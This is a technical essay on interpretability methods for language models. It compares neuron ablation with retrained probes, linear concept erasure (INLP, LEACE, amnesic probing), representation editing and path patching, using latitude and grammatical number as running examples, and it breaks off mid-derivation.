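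Real duplicates are unlikely to share their noise, so ablating one of them changes the score only slightly. In the earlier example of ten producers with independent noise, a probe on their sum has an $R^2$ of $10/11 \approx 0.91$. Ablating one producer lowers it to $9/10 = 0.90$, and chance variation between probes could hide that change. Even after ablating nine, the score is 0.5. The retrained score should therefore be plotted against $k$, up to large sets, because a flat start to the curve is weak evidence about the top-ranked neurons.

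When the score finally falls, the ablated set may contain consumers as well as producers. Restoring neurons one at a time can separate them. In the duplicate network, ablating all three neurons brings the retrained score to 0. Restoring C alone leaves it at 0, because C's inputs are still missing, while restoring either P1 or P2 alone brings it back to 0.8. This works for producers that operate in parallel. If one producer depends on another's output, restoring either alone may not raise the score, and we would have to restore them together.

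The retrained probe's score could also stay high because a later block repairs the latitude signal after the ablation. Measuring the score directly after the ablated layer, before any later block runs, rules this out.

### Why late layers give null results

For neurons in the later layers, the probe curve places a limit on what the retrained score can show. Let $x$ be the stream at the input of an MLP block, after the attention block of the same layer has written to it. The block's output is

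$$y = x + \sum_i a_i\,w_i + b$$

where $a_i$ and $w_i$ are the activation and output vector of neuron $i$, and $b$ is a constant that some models add. Mean-ablating every neuron in the block gives

$$y' = x + \sum_i \bar{a}_i\,w_i + b = x + c$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is the neuron's mean activation. The vector $c$ is the same for every place. A linear probe on $x$ with weights $v$ and intercept $t$ predicts $v \cdot x + t$, and a probe on $y'$ with the same weights and the intercept $t - v \cdot c$ makes identical predictions. The best score on $y'$ is therefore the best score on $x$:

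$$D_{\text{out}}^{-\text{all}} = D_{\text{in}}$$

Ablating the entire block lowers the retrained score at its output by $D_{\text{out}} - D_{\text{in}}$, the step the block adds to the probe curve. Where the curve is flat, this step is close to zero, so ablating every neuron in the block barely changes the score, and ablating only a few will rarely change it more.

Ablating a neuron can lower the retrained probe's score even in a block where the curve is flat. Suppose one neuron cancels latitude in the first coordinate while another in the same block writes it into the second. The curve is flat across the block because latitude is as decodable afterwards as before. But if we ablate only the neuron that writes latitude, the other still cancels it in the first coordinate, and the retrained probe's score collapses. A clear drop where the curve is flat would therefore be an interesting finding,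 since it would show that the block rewrites the variable in a new form.

This limit applies to the neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark zeroed. Their score of 0.881 for places worldwide in Llama-2-7b comes from layer 19, and Barenholtz got 0.87 for the same places at layer 24. The two probes differ in details, but the scores suggest that very little changes over those five layers. Both space neurons are in layer 20. Ablating them would almost certainly leave a new probe's score unchanged, but so would ablating almost any other neurons in that layer, including ones unrelated to latitude. An unchanged score would therefore be consistent with the neurons being consumers, but it would be little evidence that they are.

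A related experiment on a whole MLP block supports the same conclusion. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) replaces GELU, the nonlinear function in the MLP block just before the probed activations, with the identity. The block then computes only weighted sums of its normalised input, so it can hardly make anything more linearly decodable. Linear probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18 concepts, with an average gain of about one percentage point in accuracy. For these concepts, a linear probe evidently didn't need the last block's nonlinearity. The experiment doesn't isolate individual neurons, and a concept for which the probe curve was still rising might behave differently.

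The retrained score is informative mainly in the first half of the model, where the curve rises. Researchers should measure $D_{\text{out}} - D_{\text{in}}$ before ablating anything and compare it with the variation between probes trained on different samples. If a block adds 0.02 to the score and the variation is 0.01, even the effect of ablating all its neurons would be hard to detect. Because nearby places are not independent evidence, Barenholtz resampled whole countries to compute the uncertainty of differences between scores. The same method suits differences between an intact and an ablated model.

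The limit is exact only at the output of the ablated block. Later blocks work from the altered stream, so the score after them could fall by more than the ablated block's own step. Recording only the stream directly after the ablated neurons would therefore miss a producer such as the amplifier.

### What a new probe can recompute

A retrained probe may also succeed by using information other than the variable, such as the token embedding that remains in the stream. Barenholtz measured how much of Gurnee and Tegmark's result a linear probe can reproduce from that information alone. One comparison used GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. The last column of the table below shows how well each probe orders places within the same country.

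| Input to the probe | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the last token | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, embeddings averaged over the name | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |

A probe already reaches 0.49 for latitude before any attention or MLP block has run, so ablating every neuron that produces latitude would probably not bring the retrained score much below that. It therefore makes sense to express a drop as a share of what the layers add. If an ablation lowers the layer 24 score from 0.88 to 0.80, the loss is 9% of the whole score but 21% of the 0.39 gained between the embedding and layer 24.

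The practical floor may be higher still. Barenholtz also tested fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which have the advantage that someone has already established which place each name refers to. Probes on these vectors reached 0.79 for both latitude and longitude, with no transformer involved. This shows that a new probe could recover most of latitude from a place's associations with a language, a currency or neighbouring towns. If the ablation leaves those associations intact, the retrained probe's score may hardly change, even if the neurons had computed latitude in a form that the model uses.

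For some variables, a probe can memorise the answer for each token, so the test set should contain only tokens that the probe did not see in training. Suppose a model has a separate token for each of 1,000 years and a stream of 4,096 dimensions. If the 1,000 embeddings are linearly independent, a linear probe can assign any value to each of them. When the same tokens appear in training and testing, the probe scores perfectly from the embeddings alone, whichever neurons we ablate.

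For places, the corresponding precaution is to hold out whole regions, but the regions can be too large. When Barenholtz held out each continent in turn, probes on word vectors and on both transformers did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates, with $R^2$ between −0.94 and −0.22. If a probe's score is already below zero, measuring how it changes after ablation reveals little.

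The correlation within countries is more useful. A probe given only the country scores 0, and one given only the last token's embedding scores 0.10 for latitude, compared with 0.35 at layer 24. If ablating some neurons lowered this correlation but not the overall $R^2$, they would be good candidates for producers of finer location. The measure is noisy, though, because even the intact model orders places within countries poorly.

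**Choosing the probe.** A more flexible probe can recompute more of what an ablated neuron computed. Without the gated neuron that combines "Santiago" with its context, a linear probe on the residual stream fails, but a probe with a hidden layer could learn the same multiplication. Its score after retraining would stay high, so the neuron would no longer count as a producer.

Linear probes are a sensible default because a later neuron also begins by taking a weighted sum of the stream. Training a small nonlinear probe as well can help explain a drop in the linear probe's score. If only the linear score falls, the ablated neurons had made information already in the stream readable by a weighted sum. If both scores fall, the stream has probably lost the information, though a different nonlinear probe might still find it. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear and nonlinear probes scored similarly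 on intact models, but the scores may diverge after an ablation.

Small samples make the retrained score harder to interpret, because a probe with thousands of weights easily fits chance patterns. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) refitted a probe on 420 examples with 3,584 dimensions each, and a permutation test put the threshold for chance near 0.58 rather than 0.50. Sampling noise alone would raise the threshold above 0.50, and the paper doesn't separate this from the effect of refitting. A retrained score of 0.57 in that setting would not show that the variable had survived. Researchers can find the right threshold by repeatedly shuffling the labels, rerunning the entire training procedure and recording the score.

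With tens of thousands of places this is less of a concern, but training a new probe for every set of neurons takes time. Barenholtz found that probes still scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude when restricted to 300 principal components, the directions along which Llama-2's activations vary most. A reduced probe like this could be used for a first pass over many sets if the components are recomputed after each ablation. Otherwise the probe might miss latitude information that remains in a different direction.

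### Published experiments that come close

A literature search found no published experiment that ablates variable-correlated neurons in a running model and then trains a new probe at a later layer. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. Several studies include most of these steps.

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) used nearly all the parts of this method. It ranks neurons in translation models and language models by their importance for a linguistic property, then selects the top or bottom few per cent. It tests an already trained classifier with the other neurons set to zero in its input, then trains a new classifier on the selected neurons alone. In a separate experiment, it zeroes neurons in the model itself, but it measures only translation quality or perplexity and does not retrain a classifier on the ablated model.

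*Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) uses a similar design and finds that a classifier retrained on a small set of top neurons can match, and sometimes outperform, one that uses all the neurons. This shows that the selected neurons are sufficient for decoding. Testing for redundancy would also require checking whether the neurons left out are sufficient.

The closest match is *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (2024). Luo, Mok and Love tested whether decoding an animal's position requires units that resemble the brain's place cells, which respond at particular locations. They moved a virtual agent around a square area with 289 locations and recorded views in 24 directions at each. They passed these images through object-recognition networks, mainly VGG-16, and trained linear decoders for the agent's location, heading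 and distance from the nearest wall.

Luo and colleagues then ranked the units in a layer by how closely they resembled place cells, head-direction cells or border cells. They excluded the top units, retrained the decoders on the rest and repeated this with more units excluded each time. Decoding error barely changed, even when they excluded a large proportion of the highest-ranked units, and excluding the same number of random units had a similar effect. Excluding the units with the largest decoder weights increased the error more, but decoding remained possible at high exclusion rates.

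This is strong evidence of redundancy within a layer. It doesn't identify producers, because Luo and colleagues removed the units from the decoder's input rather than from the running network. In the first toy network, dropping either P's or C's coordinate from the probe's input leaves the other's copy of $a$, so a new probe still scores 0.8. Ablating P while the network runs removes both copies, and the score falls to 0. Excluding recorded activations therefore can't distinguish the producer from the consumer, even with a retrained decoder.

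In a peer review published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer also objects that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and doesn't measure spatial cognition. To support a claim about the units' role, the reviewer says, researchers would have to lesion the tuned units while the network performs a task such as navigation. Luo and colleagues reply that their networks serve as a null hypothesis, since even untrained ones contain such units and allow position to be decoded. That is a fair defence of the decoding result, but the reviewer's point still applies to any claim that the network uses these units, and a retrained probe is the wrong way to test such a claim.

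Other studies ablate neurons but don't retrain the probe. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) trains probes for a confounder, a variable that distorts the apparent effect of a treatment, inside a network that helps estimate that effect. It ablates the 10% of neurons with the highest probe weights, the 10% with the lowest, or a random 10%, and compares the resulting estimates. This shows how the network's output depends on those neurons. Fitting a new regression probe to the activations after each ablation would have shown whether the confounder could still be decoded without them.

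## Removing the variable instead of the neurons

Ablating neurons and retraining the probe can show which neurons wrote latitude into the residual stream, but it is a poor way to test whether the model needs latitude. Duplicate producers can keep latitude in the stream, and the ablated neurons may also write something else. A more direct test removes latitude itself, whichever neurons wrote it, and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged.

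### Deleting one direction

The simplest attempt uses the probe's own weights. Let $\hat{w}$ be the weight vector of a latitude probe, scaled to length 1. Subtracting each activation's component along it gives

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The frozen probe now makes the same prediction for every place. Researchers run the rest of the model on $h'$ and measure how much its performance drops. According to Jiang, they commonly take a large drop as evidence that the model depends on the variable and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't.

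Both conclusions depend on the deletion having removed the variable. In Jiang's counterexample, the stream is $(y, y)$ and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, so a retrained probe still succeeds, as it did after the consumer's ablation in the toy network. The model fails if later layers read the first coordinate, even though $y$ is still available, and succeeds if they read the second, even though its output depends on $y$.

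The deletion can fail without any duplicate. Take the two-coordinate example from Haufe and colleagues, $(s + d, d)$, with latitude $s$ and disturbance $d$. Deleting the filter direction $(1, -1)$ leaves

$$\left(d + \tfrac{s}{2},\; d + \tfrac{s}{2}\right)$$

so latitude is now in both coordinates. If $s$ and $d$ are independent and have a variance of 1, a new probe still reaches an $R^2$ of $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$.

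### Deleting directions until no probe works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat the deletion. They fit a linear probe, project its direction out of the activations, fit a new probe to what remains and continue until no linear probe does better than guessing. After $k$ rounds, the activation is

$$h' = (I - \hat{w}_k\hat{w}_k^\top)\cdots(I - \hat{w}_2\hat{w}_2^\top)(I - \hat{w}_1\hat{w}_1^\top)\,h$$

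They call the procedure *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). Each round projects the activations onto the latest probe's nullspace, which is the set of vectors to which the probe assigns zero. Ravfogel and colleagues work with categories but note that the method extends directly to linear regression, so it can also remove latitude.

In the two-coordinate example, the second round deletes the direction $(1, 1)$ and leaves $(0, 0)$. This removes latitude, but it also removes $d$, which the model may have needed for something else.

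The procedure may also leave information that a nonlinear probe can recover. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe vectors for words associated with men or women. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erases a property from BERT's activations and measures how well the model then predicts words. If accuracy falls, the model may have been using the property.

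They use two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, because losing hundreds of directions harms a model whatever they encode. The second, which they call *selectivity*, supplies the true value of the erased property as an extra input and fine-tunes the layers that follow. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

In their main experiment, Elazar and colleagues erased properties from BERT's final layer while the words were visible in the input. Erasing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, removed 264 of the 768 dimensions and lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could also tell where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing that property left word prediction accuracy at 94.2%,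 so it was evidently unnecessary for the task at this layer. They suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers.

They also erased properties from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers after them. When they erased parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal, compared with 17 to 46 points when they erased it from a higher layer. Later layers can evidently make a variable linearly decodable again, perhaps from the identity of the word, which linear erasure doesn't fully remove.

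A producer may add little to the probe curve in the intact model, because the variable is already decodable, yet restore the variable when it is missing. Erasing latitude at layer 10 doesn't test whether the model can do without it at layer 20, since a block in between may restore it. To test that, researchers have to check with new probes that latitude hasn't returned, or erase it repeatedly.

### Erasure in a single step

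*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated fitting with a formula. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the variable. For a categorical variable, this means that every category has the same average activation. The result also holds for continuous variables if the probe minimises squared error.

Among all linear maps with an added constant that meet this condition, LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least on average, as measured by squared distance. For a single variable, the formula simplifies to

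$$h' = h - a\,\hat{s}(h)$$

where $\hat{s}(h)$ is the least-squares prediction of the variable, minus its average, and $a$ is the pattern that Haufe and colleagues derive from the filter. LEACE therefore estimates latitude with the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. In the two-coordinate example, it subtracts $s$ from the first coordinate and leaves $(d, d)$. That removes latitude completely and keeps the disturbance, whereas INLP destroyed both.

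*LEACE* also repeats the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, erasing the property from one layer at a time. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, and at layer 11 with LEACE, which removed 17. The choice of erasure method can therefore affect conclusions about where the model uses a variable.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original amnesic probing experiments. The intact model predicted words with 94.1% accuracy. The table shows its accuracy after each kind of erasure and, in brackets, after erasing an equal number of random directions.

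| Erased property | INLP (random) | LEACE (random) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones in two of the three cases, so those drops are not evidence of an effect specific to grammar. With LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage than the control. The estimated drop from removing coarse parts of speech was 21 percentage points with INLP and 4 with LEACE, although after either method, new probes did about as well as, or worse than, guessing the most common class.

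Mean projection, a simpler method that removes the directions between class averages, also passed the random control in all three cases. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that one such projection works about as well as 35 rounds of INLP at keeping linear probes from recovering gender, and distorts the remaining space less.

Because LEACE changes little besides the target variable, researchers can apply it at every layer. *LEACE* fits an eraser for the first layer, runs the erased activations through that layer, fits the next eraser to the result, and so on. This stops later layers from restoring the variable in linear form. Erasing parts of speech this way raised the loss of Llama 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20.

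That is strong evidence that these models rely on part-of-speech information, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. A baseline that predicts tokens only from their frequency had a loss of 2.66 on the Pythia data, and three of the four Pythia models did worse after erasure. Missing information alone can't explain a result worse than a baseline that ignores context, so the erased activations must also have disrupted the computation in later layers, much as an unsuitable replacement value does in a neuron ablation.

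### Where BERT uses grammatical number

A behavioural score is most informative on a task that the model can't solve without the variable. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used subject-verb agreement. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go" even though the nearest noun is plural. They removed grammatical number with INLP and measured the effect on later layers and on the model's choice of verb.

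Linear probes could decode the grammatical number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly at every layer, so probe accuracy did not show where BERT uses it. The erasure experiments showed that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number, but encodes it in different subspaces for nouns and verbs. Number information passes from the noun to the verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other tokens.

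Both findings would affect an experiment on latitude. An eraser fitted to place names might miss latitude at later tokens if those tokens encode it differently. Even a perfect eraser would have little effect if it acted only on the name, after attention had already copied latitude to other tokens.

### Retraining the probe after erasure

Jiang tested directly whether deleting a probe's direction removes a variable. The main experiments use four-layer models with 128-dimensional activations, trained on three artificial tasks:

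- **Parity:** whether the number of 1s so far in a binary string is odd or even.
- **S3:** the combined result of a sequence of rearrangements of three objects, with six possible outcomes.
- **Dyck-2:** how deeply the current position is nested in a sequence of two types of bracket.

Jiang trained five architectures on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (a newer recurrent architecture), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Using four random seeds for each combination gave 60 runs. Each probe predicts the answer the model was trained to give.

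After Jiang deleted one probe direction, retrained probes scored within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. Both exceptions were Mamba models trained on Parity. In the Dyck-2 transformer, the deletion lowered task accuracy by close to a third, while the retrained probe's score did not change. On Parity and S3, deleting a single direction lowered task accuracy by at most 4.9%. The size of these drops didn't show whether the model needed the variable, because retrained probes could still read it.

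Jiang then used INLP, deleting up to 100 directions, and measured the *relative drop* in task accuracy,

$$\frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{erased}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

which is 0 if the model is unharmed and 1 if it is reduced to guessing. The table also includes Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks, with a limit of 256 directions.

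| Models and task | Drop after INLP | Drop after random deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Nine of the ten small combinations on Parity and S3 | 0.78–0.98 | 0.000–0.039 |
| Small Mamba on Parity | 0.46 | 0.000 |
| Small transformer on Dyck-2, first 32 directions | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia-160M on Parity | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned Mamba-130M on Parity | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Jiang concludes that the models depend on representations that had seemed unimportant under single-direction deletion. The contrast with random directions supports this, but most of the Parity and S3 results are unsurprising given the architecture. In almost all the small models, Jiang erased the answer at the last of the four layers, after which only the output step remains. The output layer is a linear classifier for that answer, so it should fail once no linear probe can find the answer. This argument doesn't apply to latitude,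 which a language model usually doesn't have to output.

The small models on Dyck-2 are more informative because Jiang erased nesting depth in one of the first three layers, so more blocks still had to run afterward. However, the erasure was incomplete: even with 100 of the 128 dimensions removed, new probes had an accuracy of 0.31 to 0.45, compared with 0.09 for guessing. Deleting 100 random directions was also very harmful, with relative drops of 0.31 to 0.64. The comparison at 32 directions is therefore fairer, although random deletion still caused a drop of 0.28 in the LSTM.

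**Erasure without loss of accuracy.** In one of the small Mamba runs on Parity, deleting 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 0.514, where guessing gives 0.5, yet the model lost no accuracy. Jiang notes that this is the only run in which a completed erasure had no effect, but doesn't identify the mechanism. The result is puzzling because it also occurred at the last layer. A final normalisation might turn a nonlinear trace of parity into a linear one, or the new probe might have missed a direction that the output layer uses. In either case, the probe's near-chance accuracy did not show that the model had lost the information.

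**Readable and fragile layers.** Jiang also compared the layer where a probe scored highest with the layer where deleting its single direction harmed the model most. In the fine-tuned models, the two differed on Dyck-2:

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Most harmful layer for deletion | Relative drop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 19 | 46% |

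Layers are numbered from zero, so the best layer for the probe is the last or second-to-last in each model. In Mamba, deleting the direction at the probe's best layer reduced performance by only 0.7%. These figures measure how sensitive the model is to losing one direction, not whether it needs nesting depth. The gap also didn't appear on Parity. In Pythia-160M, both peaks were at layer 11, and in Mamba, no layer was clearly more sensitive to losing the probe's direction than to losing a random one.

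The evidence comes from a single-author preprint, and the largest model in the deletion experiments has 410 million parameters. Results vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.40 for the small Mamba's drop of 0.46 and 0.35 for Pythia's drop of 0.71. Only 4 of the 16 runs with pretrained models brought the probe down to chance within the limit, so Jiang treats those drops as lower bounds. An appendix also gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, which conflict with the main text's maximum of 4.9%. The simplest recommendation, to retrain the probe before interpreting a deletion, holds despite these problems.

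### Editing latitude instead of deleting it

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the location information in two language models instead of removing it. They used DeBERTa-v2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion. They first trained probes to predict a city's coordinates from its activations. To edit an activation, they repeatedly moved it in the direction that reduced the probe's error,

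$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}$$

where $L$ is the distance or squared error between the predicted and true location. Reversing the sign makes the encoded location less accurate, and substituting another city's coordinates moves it towards that city.

Chen, Gan and colleagues used a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo. The classifier's accuracy rose when they made the encoded location in an earlier layer more accurate, fell when they made it less accurate and stayed the same when they added random noise. Moving Tokyo's encoded location towards Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and its neighbours. The scores changed too little to alter the predicted country, but the direction of the change is good evidence that the edit carried location information into later layers. But the classifier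 was not part of GPT-Neo, so this doesn't show that GPT-Neo itself uses the information.

Chen, Gan and colleagues tested this with the prompt "is located in the country of" after a city's name, editing the name's last token at layer 12. More accurate coordinates increased the share of correct next words by only 0.0018, while less accurate ones reduced it almost to zero. The researchers suggest the gain was small because GPT-Neo was already close to its best performance.

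The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because increasing the probe's error over 80 steps can push an activation far outside its normal range, which could harm any prediction. The paper reports no random control for this experiment. A fairer test would move each city to another real location by a similar distance and check whether the predicted country changes to match. The move should also leave unrelated predictions, such as the city's population, unchanged.

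### What erasure can miss or damage

Linear erasure can leave a variable in a form that later layers can still use, because MLP blocks are nonlinear. *LEACE* argues that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary because earlier research found many features in linear subspaces. Jiang reports that a nonlinear probe improved on the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points at the main layers of the small models. But that comparison used intact activations, and the results for gender associations show that a nonlinear probe can do much better than a linear one after erasure.

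*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove more by following the gradients of a nonlinear probe. Removing all information about the variable is probably unrealistic, because erasers built to defeat one kind of nonlinear probe often fail against another. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data are generated. If linear erasure harms the model more than suitable controls do, that is still evidence that the model needs the erased directions. If it does no harm, the model may be using what remains of the variable.

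Erasure can also damage a correlated feature. Suppose one coordinate contains latitude and another contains temperature, both with variance 1 and a correlation of −0.8 over a set of northern places. After LEACE, the first coordinate is zero and the second is temperature plus 0.8 times latitude. A new probe can then explain only 36% of the variance in temperature, instead of all of it. Predictions of "snow" may get worse even if the model never used latitude.

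The selectivity control doesn't solve this problem. If we give the true latitude back, the fine-tuned layers can subtract 0.8 times latitude from the second coordinate and recover temperature exactly. Performance would return to normal, which would seem to confirm that the model had needed latitude. Elazar and colleagues warn that their classifiers may rely on correlated features.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer eraser, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. If that label were temperature, SPLINCE could protect some of the temperature signal, but not the part shared with latitude, because a linear probe could then decode latitude again. A better safeguard is to test cases where latitude and temperature would lead to different predictions, such as the climate of cold mountain cities near the equator.

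An intervention can even change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Is this the subspace you are looking for?*, which Jiang cites. Suppose an activation's first coordinate contains latitude, but no later block reads it. The second coordinate is normally zero, but would promote "Europe" if it became positive. A southern place has the activation $(-1, 0)$. Deleting the direction $(1, 1)$ turns this into $(-0.5, 0.5)$ and makes "Europe" more likely. For a northern place at $(1, 0)$, the same deletion makes "Europe" less likely. The output now depends on latitude, although the intact model never used it.

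Random directions are a weak control for this problem, since few of them put much weight on one particular dormant coordinate. Jiang replies that single-direction deletion has the opposite fault, because it doesn't remove the variable at all. That reply distinguishes the two problems, but INLP and edits along a probe's gradient can still activate a dormant pathway.

In this example, a well-fitted probe would ignore the second coordinate because it never varies. The risk is greater if it varies slightly, because researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before fitting a probe. As Jiang points out, converting the weights back then gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. LEACE is less exposed to this problem because it subtracts along the pattern, which leaves any coordinate that doesn't covary with latitude unchanged.

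## What the results imply about where information is stored

Retrained probes, loss measurements and erasure all give evidence about where a model stores latitude. The results can seem contradictory, partly because researchers use "stored" in three senses.

### Three senses of "stored"

A model stores a city's latitude in its weights if those weights let it get from the tokens of "Oslo" to 60° north. The information is there even when the model isn't running. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes facts as associations that the weights encode, and points out that these associations can link directions in activation space rather than neurons. The weights could then map an Oslo direction to a latitude direction without any single neuron representing either.

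In a looser sense, a model stores latitude wherever a probe can *decode* it. Storage in this sense is a property of the activations at a particular layer and token, and it lasts for one forward pass. A probe may be able to decode latitude in many places at once, because the residual stream carries it to later layers and attention can copy it to later tokens.

Researchers may also mean the places where the model *uses* latitude, which are the components through which it affects the output.

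In the toy network with one producer, P, and one consumer, C, the location of $z$ depends on what "stored" means. P's weights bring $z$ into the stream, a probe can decode $z$ from either of two coordinates, and the output uses only the coordinate that C writes.

Ablating a neuron and retraining the probe tests whether decoding latitude at a given layer depends on that neuron's weights, while the rise in the model's loss tests whether its predictions depend on those weights.

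### Four possible results

Combining the two scores gives four possible results, each with a natural reading:

| | Loss rises | Loss holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrained score falls** | The neurons produce latitude, and the model uses it | The neurons produce latitude, but the model doesn't use it in these texts |
| **Retrained score holds** | The neurons consume latitude | The neurons have no role in latitude |

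Each reading has at least one serious rival.

If ablation lowers the retrained probe's score and raises the model's loss, the neurons may help the model recognise the place, so that ablating them damages everything it knows about a city such as Oslo, including its latitude. Training new probes for other facts about the same places, such as their main language, would reveal this. A second check is to write only the missing latitude back into the residual stream. If the loss returns to normal, the missing latitude explains the harm.

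If ablation lowers the retrained probe's score but doesn't raise the model's loss, a later layer may have rebuilt latitude before the model needed it, or the model may use a nonlinear form of latitude that the probe can't read. Training new probes at later layers tests for rebuilding, and a nonlinear probe can look for a nonlinear form. Researchers should also measure the loss on tokens that depend on latitude.

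If ablating a neuron raises the model's loss but doesn't lower the retrained probe's score, the neuron may be a consumer of latitude. It could also be a producer with a duplicate, or a neuron that has nothing to do with latitude and only regulates the model's confidence. We can test for duplicates by ablating the neuron together with other candidates. To test whether it reads latitude, we can shift the residual stream along latitude's pattern just before the neuron and see whether its activation changes accordingly.

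If ablating a neuron changes neither the retrained probe's score nor the model's loss, the neuron may still be a producer or a consumer, because another neuron with the same function can compensate for it. Ablating larger sets of neurons, or activating one neuron where it is normally inactive, may reveal such neurons.

We should say that a score "holds" only if the confidence interval for its change excludes any drop large enough to matter. For example, the layers of Llama-2-7B raise a probe's $R^2$ for latitude by about 0.39 over what it gets from token embeddings. If we decide in advance that losing 5% of this gain would matter, the threshold is a drop of about 0.02. An interval from −0.05 to 0.03 then doesn't show that the score held, even though it includes zero, because it also includes drops larger than 0.02.

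### Path patching

The two scores treat a neuron's effect as a single quantity. *Path patching* divides the effect according to the route it takes through the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses it to trace how attention heads in GPT-2 small affect one another and the output. With one prompt about Oslo and another about Nairobi, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the activations.
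2. Run the Oslo prompt again, but give one component, the sender, its activation from the Nairobi prompt. Freeze the other attention heads at their Oslo values, and save the input or activation that a chosen receiver now gets.
3. Run the Oslo prompt once more, change only the receiver to the saved value and measure the output.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. But *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputes the MLP blocks in the second step, so this effect includes routes through later MLPs. To isolate what a neuron writes straight to the output, we have to freeze those blocks too.

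Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalise the method to any set of paths. They copy every component whose output is used by several others, so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis being tested receive a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the output doesn't change.

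Path patching has been tried on *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a phrase that has occurred before. In a two-layer model, the paths in the simplest account of these heads explained only 28.2% of their effect on the loss. Adding further paths through the first layer raised the share to 48.6%. The hypothesis that a neuron affects the output only through latitude could also be incomplete, and path patching would measure how much of the neuron's effect it misses.

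For that hypothesis, the path has to run through a direction and not just through components. Ablating a neuron changes the stream by $\delta = (\tilde{a} - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$. We can split this into two parts,

$$\delta = (v \cdot \delta)\,p + \left[\delta - (v \cdot \delta)\,p\right]$$

where $v$ is the latitude probe's filter and $p$ is its pattern, scaled so that $v \cdot p = 1$. The first part changes the probe's estimate of latitude by exactly as much as the ablation does. The part in brackets leaves the estimate unchanged.

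Three runs then separate the routes. The first passes only the latitude part of $\delta$ to the later blocks, and the second passes them only the remainder. The third adds all of $\delta$ to the final stream with the later blocks frozen, which gives the direct effect on the output. The three effects needn't sum to the total because later layers are nonlinear.

This can identify a producer that a retrained probe misses. In the toy network with duplicate producers, P1 and P2 each write $a$, and C writes their average into a third coordinate, which the output reads. Before C runs, the stream's first two coordinates are $(a, a)$. The filter with the smallest norm is $(0.4, 0.4)$, and the pattern is $(1.25, 1.25)$. Ablating P1 changes the stream by

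$$(-a,\, 0) = (-0.5a,\, -0.5a) + (-0.5a,\, 0.5a)$$

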